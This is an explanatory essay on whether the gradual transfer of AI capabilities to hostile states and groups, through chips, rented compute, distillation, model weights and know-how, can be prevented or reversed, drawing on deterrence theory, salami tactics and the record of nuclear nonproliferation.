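# Can the gradual transfer of AI capabilities to hostile actors be prevented or reversed?

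## What is transferred, to whom, and what prevention and reversal mean

Most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are American, and the United States treats their systems' capabilities as a matter of national security. States and groups that a country developing AI regards as hostile can acquire such capabilities gradually, by buying or renting hardware, collecting a system's answers, downloading or stealing its files, and recruiting people who know how to build one. Governments try to prevent this with export controls, security rules, prosecutions and threats. If they act late, they must also try to reverse transfers that have already happened.

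A case from 2025 shows how ordinary the steps can look. Huang and Lin reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025) that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training material. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre and planned to build a model there and take it back to China. US rules barred the sale of such chips to China, but in this case none went there. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the Malaysian trade ministry said that Malaysian law did not class the servers as controlled goods and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

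Two more steps, hypothetical here but common among Chinese developers, would complete the sequence. Before the trip, the company puts thousands of difficult questions to an American model and keeps the answers as training material. After the trip, it publishes the finished model for anyone to download. A capability has then crossed a border through a subscription, a lease, two flights and a web page, and a government would struggle to say which step was decisive. Strategists use the term "salami tactics" for a series of steps that are each too small to provoke serious retaliation. The legal position was also unclear. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control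 agency, restricted the practice and said its rules had forbidden it since 2023.

### The five channels

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model does well on examples. The weights can be stored in a file. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train a model and later to run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may not be one today.

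Chips give the receiver lasting capacity for any task, including training new models and running existing ones. Frontier training takes thousands of chips working together, so a few are of little use for it, and the owner also needs electricity, fast memory, data and engineers. Some chips are smuggled, and others are bought legally. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes smugglers who replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and Chinese buyers who lawfully bought more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits.

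Rented compute, or "remote access", means using chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. During the lease, the customer has the same training capacity as if it owned the chips. The provider can cut off access at any time, but the customer keeps the model it has built. Writing before the November rule, 80,000 Hours considered renting the largest route by which Chinese firms gained access to American chips.

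Model outputs are the answers a model returns to its users. A developer can pass on chosen skills at low cost by training a second model on these outputs, a technique known as distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation does not reproduce everything the stronger model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The same researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on others' breakthroughs.

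A receiver who gets the weights has the finished model. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards without the original developer seeing any of this. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares such a model to a helper that "you just get to take home". The file doesn't include the training data or the methods behind the model, so a holder who can use it may still be unable to build its successor. Weights can be stolen, leaked or published by the developer, and a model whose weights are published is called "open-weight". A limited release can quickly become a general one. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* describes how Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and users posted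 them on several websites within a week.

Know-how, finally, spreads through people and published papers. Unlike any other channel on its own, it lets the receiver repeat a result and improve on it without further access to the source. But it doesn't supply chips, and a paper seldom includes all the small decisions that made an experiment work. The word "transfer" also fits know-how worst of all the channels, because much of what China knows about AI did not come from the United States. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work.

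### The acquirers

A rival great power has its own AI programme. China has engineers, large technology companies and a domestic chip industry, though a weaker one, so a transfer mostly speeds up or enlarges work that would go on anyway. The blocking state measures its loss in months of lead and in how much compute its rival can use. Because such a rival also has much to lose, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that great powers can restrain one another's intent by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance.

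The same transfer may give a smaller hostile state something it could not have built itself. A country without the chips to train a frontier model might well find enough to run one, which makes weights far more valuable to it than a modest shipment of hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues class "small pariah states" with terrorists as rogue actors, and argue that because rogue actors are less predictable, others must limit rogue actors' capabilities instead of relying on threats. This grouping is somewhat doubtful, because a small state has far more that an opponent can threaten than a terrorist cell does, including territory, banks and foreign trade.

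A criminal or terrorist group needs only one model that is good enough for one job, not a whole AI programme. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies which indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. It adds that several companies put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A six-month delay could matter a good deal between great powers, but it protects nobody against such a group unless someone uses the time to improve defences, and a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one appears.

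Capabilities that reach one of these acquirers can spread to the others. If a company in a rival state publishes the weights of a model it built with foreign help, criminals and small states can download them the same day. Similarly, the Centre for Future Generations says that a file one government steals for its own use may later leak, with effects everywhere.

The state blocking a transfer decides whether an acquirer is "hostile". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, whatever the companies intend. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others in that group. Most of the acquirers in the Chinese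 case are commercial firms. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than government direction. American policy has not been uniform either. 80,000 Hours notes that in January 2026 Washington approved the sale to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips.

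Beijing describes the same events differently, and its statements imply that the United States is the one upsetting a settled state of affairs. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July 2026 that distillation is a standard technique, though they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Asked about the Malaysian case, the foreign ministry objected to other countries being coerced into restricting their cooperation with China. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that by September China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

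### Threats, demands and obstacles

The disagreement matters in practice because the standard terms for coercion are defined relative to the status quo. Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep someone from doing what they have not yet done. Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone stop, undo or give up what they are already doing or already have. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) uses this distinction, which goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling. A landlord who puts up a sign threatening to tow cars from a private parking bay is practising deterrence. If he clamps the wheel of a car already parked there to make the driver pay and leave, he is practising compellence.

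The November rule contains both deterrence and compellence. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, which is a deterrent for a government that has so far tolerated none. The rule also compels data-centre operators who already served restricted customers, because it gave them 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Other threats are harder to classify. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that covert, industrial-scale distillation could lead to sanctions and to a place on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. This was worded as deterrence, but the American agencies date the practice to late 2024 at the latest, so for the firms concerned it was a demand to stop something they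 were already doing.

Denial and punishment are two ways of backing up either kind of policy. Denial makes an act fail or makes it too hard to be worth attempting. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a car owner who fits an anti-theft device and leaves nothing valuable on the seats. Punishment imposes a penalty afterwards, as when a court fines the thief. In AI, a developer practises denial when it blocks accounts that harvest its model's answers. Singapore turned to punishment in March 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to China. A lock stops a thief even if nobody has identified him and he fears nothing. Punishment requires a culprit whom the state can identify and reach, which is a large part of why denial matters more against terrorists than against governments.

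Lonergan writes that a threat works only if the other side understands it, believes it, expects to lose more by defying it than by complying, and believes that compliance will spare it. Strategists tend to underrate this last condition. A Chinese company that expects to be put on the Entity List whatever it does has no reason to stop distilling.

### Four aims

Debates about whether controls "work" are often confused because the participants have different aims in mind. After DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, many people, including Nvidia's chief executive, declared that the chip controls had failed. They had failed if the aim was to keep China from building such a model, but the release alone did little to settle whether they had delayed such models or made them scarcer.

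Stopping a transfer means that the acquirer does not get the capability at all. One leaked copy of a model's weights is a complete failure, but chip controls can still succeed if a few servers are smuggled, because a few servers are not enough for a frontier programme. Success has to be judged by what the acquirer can do, not just by whether one route is closed, because a company that loses its lease in Malaysia may turn to smugglers or domestic chips.

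Slowing a transfer means delaying a capability that will arrive anyway, or reducing how much of it arrives. The November rule is an example. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence once a data centre provides a restricted company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and smaller rentals fall below the threshold. Such a policy succeeds if the lag is longer than it would have been without the policy. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so any claim of success depends on an estimate.

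Reversal in the strict sense means taking a capability back so that the acquirer can no longer use it. The prospects differ sharply by channel. A provider of rented computing power can end a customer's access within hours, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. A state can in principle recover chips or disable them. To reverse a transfer of model weights, it would have to find and delete every copy and then confirm that none remained, which is why the Centre for Future Generations regards the spread of a model as irreversible. There is no procedure for taking back what an engineer has learned.

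The remaining aim is to make the capability less useful to an acquirer who keeps it. Software companies can repair the flaws that an AI-equipped attacker would exploit, and laboratories that synthesise DNA can refuse orders for known pathogens. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, defended open-weight models, partly by arguing that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers'. Success means that attacks fail more often or do less damage, even though the number of copies in hostile hands has not fallen. A state trying to block a transfer to a rival state can also develop better models, so that the copied one is out of date by the time the rival uses it. Better models elsewhere don't make the copy less useful to a group that wants a pathogen, so only better defences can do that.

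## Why threats are weak against small steps

A government that wants to stop or slow a transfer has good reason to try a threat first, because it never has to carry out a threat that works. But small steps weaken threats. Strategists worked out how during the Cold War while thinking about borders and islands, and only part of their reasoning applies to AI.

### Intrusions below the threshold

Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) contains the best-known account of this weakness. Schelling describes a child whose parents tell him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, walks about and goes slightly deeper, and no movement differs enough from the one before to call for punishment. Similarly, a state that has promised to defend a border will not start a war over a few lost soldiers, so it always tolerates some trespass, and usually neither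 side knows exactly how much. An intruder can therefore begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" (Schelling, quoted in Maass's *Salami Tactics*, 2021) and go further by degrees. If anyone objects early on, the intruder can call the intrusion a mistake and withdraw without embarrassment.

Even if a state announces a red line, a point beyond which it threatens to respond, an intruder who knows where the line is can go right up to it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, warns that a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea", and that a state able to deter an all-out attack may still fail to deter a small seizure.

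Altman explains the difference with a robbery. A man with a gun wants a rich man's wallet. He can shoot the owner and take it, which is brute force; demand it and threaten to shoot, which is coercion; or grab it and bet that the owner will not attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli. A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, which that side must then accept or act to reverse. The robber needs no credible threat to grab the wallet, and the owner has to decide whether to start a fight. Salami tactics are repeated small faits accomplis, but a fait accompli can also be a single large act. War on the Rocks gives the example of Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956.

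By Altman's count, as Maass reports it, states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat since the First World War. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports 112 successful land grabs between 1918 and 2016, which at that ratio implies only about a dozen gains by threat. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918 and says that only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to a war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases.

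The nine-to-one ratio compares numbers of gains, not success rates, and states may have tried seizure more often than threats. Seizure is also risky. Altman's later book, described in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024 and argues that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, thinks such gambles depend much more on how much each side seems to care about the prize than on which side has the better weapons. On this reading, Argentina's leaders went ahead because they did not believe that Britain would fight.

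### When giving way is rational

Even a strong, careful defender may give way in these cases, as Maass shows with a two-stage model. A state first decides whether to attempt a fait accompli. It weighs the influence it would gain now and the further gains it expects later against what it would give up to make the attempt and the punishment it might suffer. If it goes ahead, its rival must either accept the result or retaliate. Let C be what the rival would lose by retaliating, v the chance that retaliation reverses the change, i the influence the rival has just lost, and x the further losses it expects if it does nothing. The rival gives way when C > v(i + x).

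Salami tactics work by keeping i small. Maass derives five conditions that make them attractive to an expanding state: retaliating would hurt the rival badly, the rival could probably not reverse the change, the change is easy to make, the expanding state can calm the rival's fear of further steps, and it expects further gains.

His main historical case, the American acquisition of Florida from Spain, meets all five. Spain's empire was collapsing, and a war with the United States might have finished it. In 1810 President Madison sent a single agent to encourage rebellion in West Florida, and when rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, he annexed the district. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized almost every remaining Spanish fort in Florida, and the government told Spain that he had exceeded his orders. Throughout, the American government cited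 self-defence and lawless borderlands, and it offered Spain a firm boundary further west. Spain ceded Florida in 1819, but six years later the Americans were asking Mexico to move the western boundary.

Maass's model also allows for a state that expects punishment but goes ahead anyway, because the gain is large and the rival is unlikely to reverse it. He counts Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea as such a case. Russia could foresee sanctions, though probably not how severe they would be. By the end of 2015 its prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion, but Russia kept Crimea. The example matters for AI policy because governments often judge sanctions by how much harm they do, and even very harmful sanctions can fail to change the target's decision.

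### A worked example

A simplified version of Maass's condition, with invented numbers, shows how a defender's reasons to act run out. Maass uses one chance, v, both for undoing the latest step and for preventing later losses. The two come apart when a step is irreversible, so the simplification separates them. The defender responds if

r·s + d·p·F > C

where s is the value of this step, r is the chance of undoing it, F is what the defender still has to lose, p is its belief that more steps will follow, d is the chance that a response stops them, and C is the cost of responding.

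Suppose that 100 units are at stake, the acquirer takes them 5 at a time, and d and p are both 0.5. The defender gains by responding only if a response is worth more than 20 units. If nobody can undo a step, r is 0 and the first term disappears. After the first step 95 units remain, so a response is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 95, or 23.75, and the defender gains by responding. It also gains by responding after the second and third steps. It breaks even after the fourth, and from the fifth onwards it loses by responding, although after the fifth step it still holds three-quarters of what it began with.

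| Step | Still to lose (F) | Cannot be undone (r = 0) | Can certainly be undone (r = 1) | Cannot be undone, but suspicion grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 23.75 | 28.75 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 90 | 22.50 | 27.50 | 13.50 |
| 3 | 85 | 21.25 | 26.25 | 17.00 |
| 4 | 80 | 20.00 | 25.00 | 20.00 |
| 5 | 75 | 18.75 | 23.75 | 22.50 |
| 6 | 70 | 17.50 | 22.50 | 24.50 |
| 7 | 65 | 16.25 | 21.25 | 26.00 |
| 8 | 60 | 15.00 | 20.00 | 27.00 |
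| 9 | 55 | 13.75 | 18.75 | 27.50 |

The last three columns give the value of responding, which has to exceed 20. In the final column, p starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 with every step.

The result depends heavily on whether the defender expects more steps. If p is 0.4 instead of 0.5, responding to the first step is worth only 19, and no later response is worth more, so the defender never acts. Modest reassurance from the acquirer is enough to lower p by that much. If the defender is certain that more steps will come, responding is worthwhile through the eleventh step.

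In practice p is likely to start low and rise, because the steps themselves are the evidence of a campaign. In the final column, the defender has no reason to act until the fifth step, by which time a quarter of the prize is gone. It is then willing to respond for a while, but the amount it can still save is already shrinking as it becomes certain of the campaign.

Small steps limit how much reversibility helps the defender. Even if a response is certain to undo the latest step, that adds only 5 units to the value of responding and makes it worthwhile for seven steps instead of three. If the hostile actor seized all 100 units at once, the defender would be justified in responding if it had just over a one-in-five chance of undoing the seizure.

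When a step cannot be undone, the only reason to respond is to stop the next one. A defender who can't name the next step, or can't say how responding would prevent it, is punishing for its own sake. At the last step nothing remains to protect, so a response is worth nothing. This reasoning leaves out one motive that sometimes matters, the wish to show resolve to other potential acquirers. Maass thinks that governments occasionally fight over minor interests for the sake of their reputation, but he treats this as the exception.

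### Concessions that strengthen the other side

The example also favors the defender by assuming that responding later is no harder than responding now. Robert Powell's *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996) deals with a state that is losing ground to a rival whose aims it does not know. A concession may satisfy a rival that wants little, but one that wants a great deal will come back stronger and ask for more. James Fearon's conference paper *Bargaining Over Objects That Influence Future Bargaining Power*, from the same period, examines prizes that are sources of strength, such as a hilltop or a province with factories. A state that gives up part of such a prize is less able to defend the rest.

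Fearon concludes that this kind of bargaining need not lead to war if the parties can divide the prize finely enough. The stronger side can always ask for an amount just small enough that the weaker side would rather give it up than fight, so the weaker side loses gradually and without a war. Maass notes Thomas Chadefaux's later objection that the result fails when the two sides value the future differently. A defender who cares more about distant losses than the acquirer does about distant gains may prefer to fight early.

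In the numerical example, this effect raises C. If each step strengthens the acquirer enough to add one unit to the cost of the next response, responding is worthwhile for two steps instead of three. Chips are the AI transfer most like Fearon's prizes, because their owner can use them to train new models and to support the industry that will eventually make their replacements. A set of copied answers also strengthens the receiver, but in fewer ways.

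A state can also choose a course between fighting and giving way, which Peter Schram calls "hassling". *Hassling* (Schram 2021) studies how states use low-level military operations outside war to avoid preventive war, although academics had tended to regard such operations as destabilising. The defender uses limited conflict to slow its rival's rise, and so has less reason to fight a large war before the rival becomes too strong. *Hassling as Money Burning* explains the same outcome differently. If costly low-level activity would continue even after a larger war, the winner would gain less, which makes the larger war less tempting.

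Hassling can also backfire. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram considers a defender whose ability to hassle is secret, so the rising state doesn't know how fast it can grow before provoking a response. Becoming better at hassling may leave this defender worse off, because the rising state adapts. For instance, an AI developer facing frequent but limited obstruction might spread its purchases over more intermediaries or invest in domestic suppliers sooner than planned.

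Most government measures against AI transfers involve even less force than Schram's low level. Governments refuse licences, intercept shipments and press companies to close accounts. The aim is similar, to slow a rival without giving up too much, but these measures are closer to policing than to combat. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose under the name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is much closer to what Schram had in mind.

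### How far the five conditions hold for AI

Retaliating over an AI transfer carries commercial and diplomatic risks, rather than the risk of war that Maass's cases suggest. American companies lose customers, and China has warned of countermeasures. This harm is still large compared with a single small step. Closing an account used to harvest a model's answers is easy, but putting a company the size of Alibaba on the Entity List would also disrupt firms that trade with it. The condition therefore holds for severe penalties but not for mild ones, so the blocking state has more usable responses than Spain had in Florida.

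The difficulty of reversal is the part of the comparison that best fits AI, and for some channels reversal is even harder. Russian troops could leave Crimea, so reversal there is possible, though with terrible losses. Nobody can reliably take back model weights or know-how, whatever losses they accept, so r is close to zero for both. It is much higher for rented computing power, at least until the customer has trained a model.

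Small steps also take few resources. Madison needed one agent and some discontented settlers, and a distillation campaign needs little more than accounts and questions. But some steps are easy partly because they are allowed, and the theory of faits accomplis fits these poorly, because a fait accompli happens without the other side's consent. When a Chinese firm buys graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, the seller agrees to the sale and the American government has chosen not to forbid it. Washington explicitly approved the sale of H200 chips in January 2026. A state can't deter what its own rules allow, and if it punishes a lawful purchase afterwards, buyers learn that following the rules won't protect them.

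Maass's remaining conditions concern expectations, and the first is the defender's fear of further steps. An acquirer can lower that fear by claiming a legitimate purpose and by blaming third parties. Chinese officials' description of distillation as a standard technique supports a claim of legitimacy, whether or not they intend it to, and the role of private firms distances the state from the acquisitions. But the comparison with Madison's agents assumes that someone is directing the campaign. Kofman complains that American planners read strategies into an adversary's capabilities. The same mistake is easy to make with trade records, because hundreds of purchases by companies that all want good chips will look like a plan even if there is none.

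Many independent buyers may be harder for the defender to deal with than a coordinated plan. The defender can be certain that more steps will follow, so p is 1. But punishing one company may do little to restrain the others, so d might be only 0.1. In the worked example, a response to the first step would then be worth 9.5, less than half its cost. A single government directing the steps could at least call them off. This is one reason to press Beijing as well as individual companies, provided that Beijing has enough influence over them.

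The acquirer usually has strong hopes of further gains, since one generation of models helps engineers build the next. But the gains do not accumulate as territory does. Ukraine lost the use of Crimea when Russia took it, whereas an American developer still has its model after a competitor copies it. Maass's model treats influence as zero-sum, but with AI the blocking state loses its lead, and the size of that loss depends on how soon the acquirer would have caught up on its own and how quickly the copied system goes out of date. The two sides may value the same step very differently, which Maass expects to make the rival's reaction harder to predict and the acquirer's plans more likely to fail.

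Kofman's second category of faits accomplis may be a better comparison than land. He argues that nuclear powers mostly use them against one another to improve their strategic position, as the Soviet Union did by placing missiles in Cuba in 1962 and Russia did by occupying Pristina airport in 1999. A large computing cluster is such a position because it is valuable for what it lets its owner do next. The idea of slices doesn't apply to a terrorist group that needs only one model. The defender has no later steps to prevent, and if it can't recall the file, responding to that group afterward serves no deterrent purpose.

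### What could restore the threat

An obvious remedy is to respond to the total of the acquirer's steps rather than only to the latest one. US rules on rented computing power already use a cumulative threshold for chips. How well this works depends on whether the steps can be reversed. If a response has an even chance of undoing all the steps so far, its value in the worked example rises from 26.25 after the first step to 30 after the fourth and keeps rising, so delay no longer favours the acquirer. If the steps are irreversible, counting them together recovers nothing, but it can still alert the defender to a pattern and so raise p earlier, which is useful when suspicion would otherwise come too late. Counting also requires a common unit. Chip performance has one, but there is no agreed way to add a thousand server-hours to ten thousand copied answers and two recruited engineers.

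Small automatic penalties reduce the burden of responding (C). Maass advises governments to develop a range of less burdensome, non-military responses, since nobody believes a threat of war over a minor interest. Making them automatic also spares officials from deciding each time whether a step is worth a quarrel. If C falls from 20 to 4 and everything else stays the same, responding to irreversible steps is worthwhile for the first sixteen instead of the first three. However, a penalty that is easy to impose may also be easy to bear. If d falls by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.1, responding is again worthwhile for only three steps and breaks even at the fourth. An acquirer will treat a predictable fine as part of the purchase price if the capability is worth more to it than the fine. Automatic penalties should therefore be light for the government that imposes them but heavy for the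 acquirer, and such measures are hard to find between large trading partners.

Schelling thought that some deliberate ambiguity might help. A state that cannot mark every boundary clearly may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't need to. Suppose a step is worth 5 to the acquirer, but it would lose 30 if the defender responded. Even a one-in-five chance of a response makes the expected loss 6, so the step is no longer attractive. But if the acquirer also expects 20 in later gains from the step, it becomes attractive despite the risk. The defender must also respond occasionally in cases where responding does it more harm than good, or its reputation will fade.

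Ambiguity suits threats between governments better than it suits export law, because a company that wants to obey the rules needs to know what they are. Maass himself recommends clear and consistent signals, arguing that even a superpower deters little if others can reasonably doubt its will to act. A workable compromise is to publish exactly what is forbidden, but not how the government will detect violations or how severely it will respond.

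The remaining approach is to put an obstacle in place before the acquirer takes the step, so that the acquirer is the one who has to escalate. Sweden stationed a small force on the island of Gotland, so anyone who wanted the island would have to attack Swedish soldiers. Kofman calls this a cheap precaution. Altman thinks such tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis, with the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin as the precedent, but he adds that deploying them can provoke the other side. Maass puts less trust in a force meant mainly to signal that others will come later, and wants forward troops to be able to defend the ground themselves.

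Like a garrison, a licence requirement or an identity check leaves the other side to choose whether to escalate. An acquirer who could otherwise place an order, and leave the government to decide whether to make trouble, must instead lie, smuggle or steal. Prosecutors can then charge an ordinary crime, as they did when Singapore brought fraud charges over chip shipments. Unlike an attack on soldiers, however, a false customs declaration does not create the anger that can push a reluctant government to act. Because a breach is unlikely to provoke much of a response, an AI safeguard has to make the transfer fail by itself.

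This is also why Maass's advice suits copyable capabilities better than Altman's. Altman recommends that states concentrate more on deterring and reversing faits accomplis than on defending against them. That is sensible for a small island, which the owner can retake. The owner of a stolen file has nothing to retake, so the defender has to act before the copy leaves. Even then, a barrier only shifts the burden if the acquirer has to cross it, and anyone can download a model that its developer has published without crossing one.

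## Whether prevention is easier than reversal: the record of weapons programmes

A government that fails to block the transfer of a capability can still demand that the acquirer give it up. Strategists generally expect such demands to fail more often than warnings do. Nuclear weapons provide the best test, because since 1945 states have started nuclear programmes, slowed them, abandoned them and in one case dismantled finished bombs, often under foreign pressure. Rollback here means surrendering or dismantling an existing weapons capability or programme. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) uses the word more loosely, for any reduction in a programme, even one that leaves much of it in place.

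### Why a demand is harder to enforce than a warning

Schelling gave several reasons in *Arms and Influence* why compelling a state is harder than deterring it. A state that deters can announce its threat and wait, since nothing happens unless the other side moves. To compel, a state has to move first, by imposing sanctions or sending ships, and often has to keep up the pressure until the target acts. The state making the demand therefore has the last clear chance to avoid a fight, and the target knows this, so it has reason to suspect a bluff.

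A demand also needs a deadline, because without one the target can talk, promise and delay, whereas a warning can stand for decades. Schelling thought deadlines indispensable, but Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, notes that explicit ones are rare in practice because leaders want to keep their options open.

Demands also tend to be more open-ended than warnings. "Do not cross this border" specifies where the target must stay, whereas "withdraw" leaves open how far, and what the next demand will be. Sechser credits the political scientist Barry Posen with a related point, that giving in to a demand invites more demands but heeding a warning does not. A government that heeds a warning can also claim that it never meant to act, but if it shuts a factory or hands over a stockpile, its public and its rivals can see that it gave in.

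A fait accompli shifts all these burdens onto the defender. If a state seizes an island and then warns the former owner to stay away, Sechser counts the warning as deterrence, because the owner can comply by doing nothing. The owner must now move first, set a deadline and say how much it wants back. A company that already runs smuggled chips has the same advantage as the state that seized the island.

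Loss aversion, the tendency of most people to dislike losing a thing more than they like gaining it, may add to the difficulty. In an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted about $7 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and cash valued the mug at about $3. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, so the groups differed only in whether they already thought of the mug as theirs. If governments behave in the same way, a threat that would stop a state from building a reactor may be too weak to make it close one it already has.

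The mug experiments may not apply to weapons programmes, however. The economist John List later found that the effect was much weaker among experienced traders of sports cards, and a cabinet deliberates in ways that a student with a mug does not. A running programme also has a budget, a workforce and officials whose careers depend on it, which could produce the same resistance without loss aversion. Sechser mentions loss aversion as one of several possible explanations, and his data do not test it.

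### The record of compellent threats

Sechser collected 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force. He left out vague demands, threats made during a war, and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent. Only voluntary compliance counted, so the threat against Iraq over Kuwait in 1990 was a failure because Iraq refused to leave, even though an American-led coalition later drove its army out.

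| Condition | Full compliance where it held | Full compliance where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger outspent the target on its military | 59 of 163 (36.2%) | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |
| The challenger had nuclear weapons and the target had none | 6 of 33 (18.2%) | 81 of 177 (45.8%) |
| The challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres | 81 of 162 (50.0%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |

Richer and better-armed states did worse, contrary to what most people would expect. Sechser has argued elsewhere that a target has more reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger, because a reputation for yielding matters more when that challenger may come back. Powerful states may also save explicit threats for opponents who have already resisted quieter pressure. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right, because it compares groups of cases without adjusting for other differences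 between them.

The chapter *Standoffs* in Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) covers more than 200 compellent threats and finds that nuclear states succeed no more often than others, even when they have nuclear superiority over the opponent. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because the survival of the state making the demand is rarely at stake, so the consequences of carrying out a nuclear threat would be far too severe for it. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage can help once a crisis is under way, but they put the success rate of nuclear compellence at only 30 per cent.

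American threats in general have succeeded about as rarely. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites estimated success rates of 18, 29 and 31 per cent, depending on how one counts. He argues that threats fail less because they lack force than because targets doubt that complying will spare them. Steps that make a threat more believable, such as recruiting allies or passing sanctions laws, can also make the punishment harder to call off.

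None of these figures shows that deterrence works better. Sechser's collection contains no deterrent threats, so it provides no success rate for deterrence to compare with the 41 per cent. To calculate one, a researcher would have to count the attacks and weapons programmes that threats prevented, which is hard because it requires knowing what would-be challengers intended. Lebow and Stein (1990) examined two prominent studies of deterrence and found that neither dealt adequately with this problem.

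### Sanctions and the programmes that never began

The same gap makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a nuclear programme already under way. The sanctions succeeded in three cases, and the failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Yet the book concludes that sanctions have been an effective tool against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its reviewers in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) largely accept that conclusion.

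Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, explains why by comparing sanctions to speeding fines. Judging whether fines work means considering the drivers who slow down as well as the number of tickets. Leaders who expect sanctions to hurt will not start a programme. Those who do start one have usually decided that they can bear the penalty, so imposing it seldom changes their minds.

Studying only the sanctions that were imposed can make the policy look far less successful than it was. Suppose that 30 states consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 20 of them. The other ten go ahead, and sanctions later stop one. The success rate of imposed sanctions is 10 per cent, although the policy stopped 21 of the 30 states. It is just as easy to overstate the policy's success. If 15 of the 20 would have lost interest without any threat, the policy stopped only six.

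Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tried to separate these possibilities with a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. Before the late 1970s, the United States did not consistently punish states that sought the bomb. Congress then passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. If the threat worked, it should have had the most effect on states that depended on American trade, aid and protection, and Miller finds that highly dependent states were deterred from starting programmes. The states that still tried tended to be insulated and inward-looking, which is why the sanctions imposed on them achieved so little.

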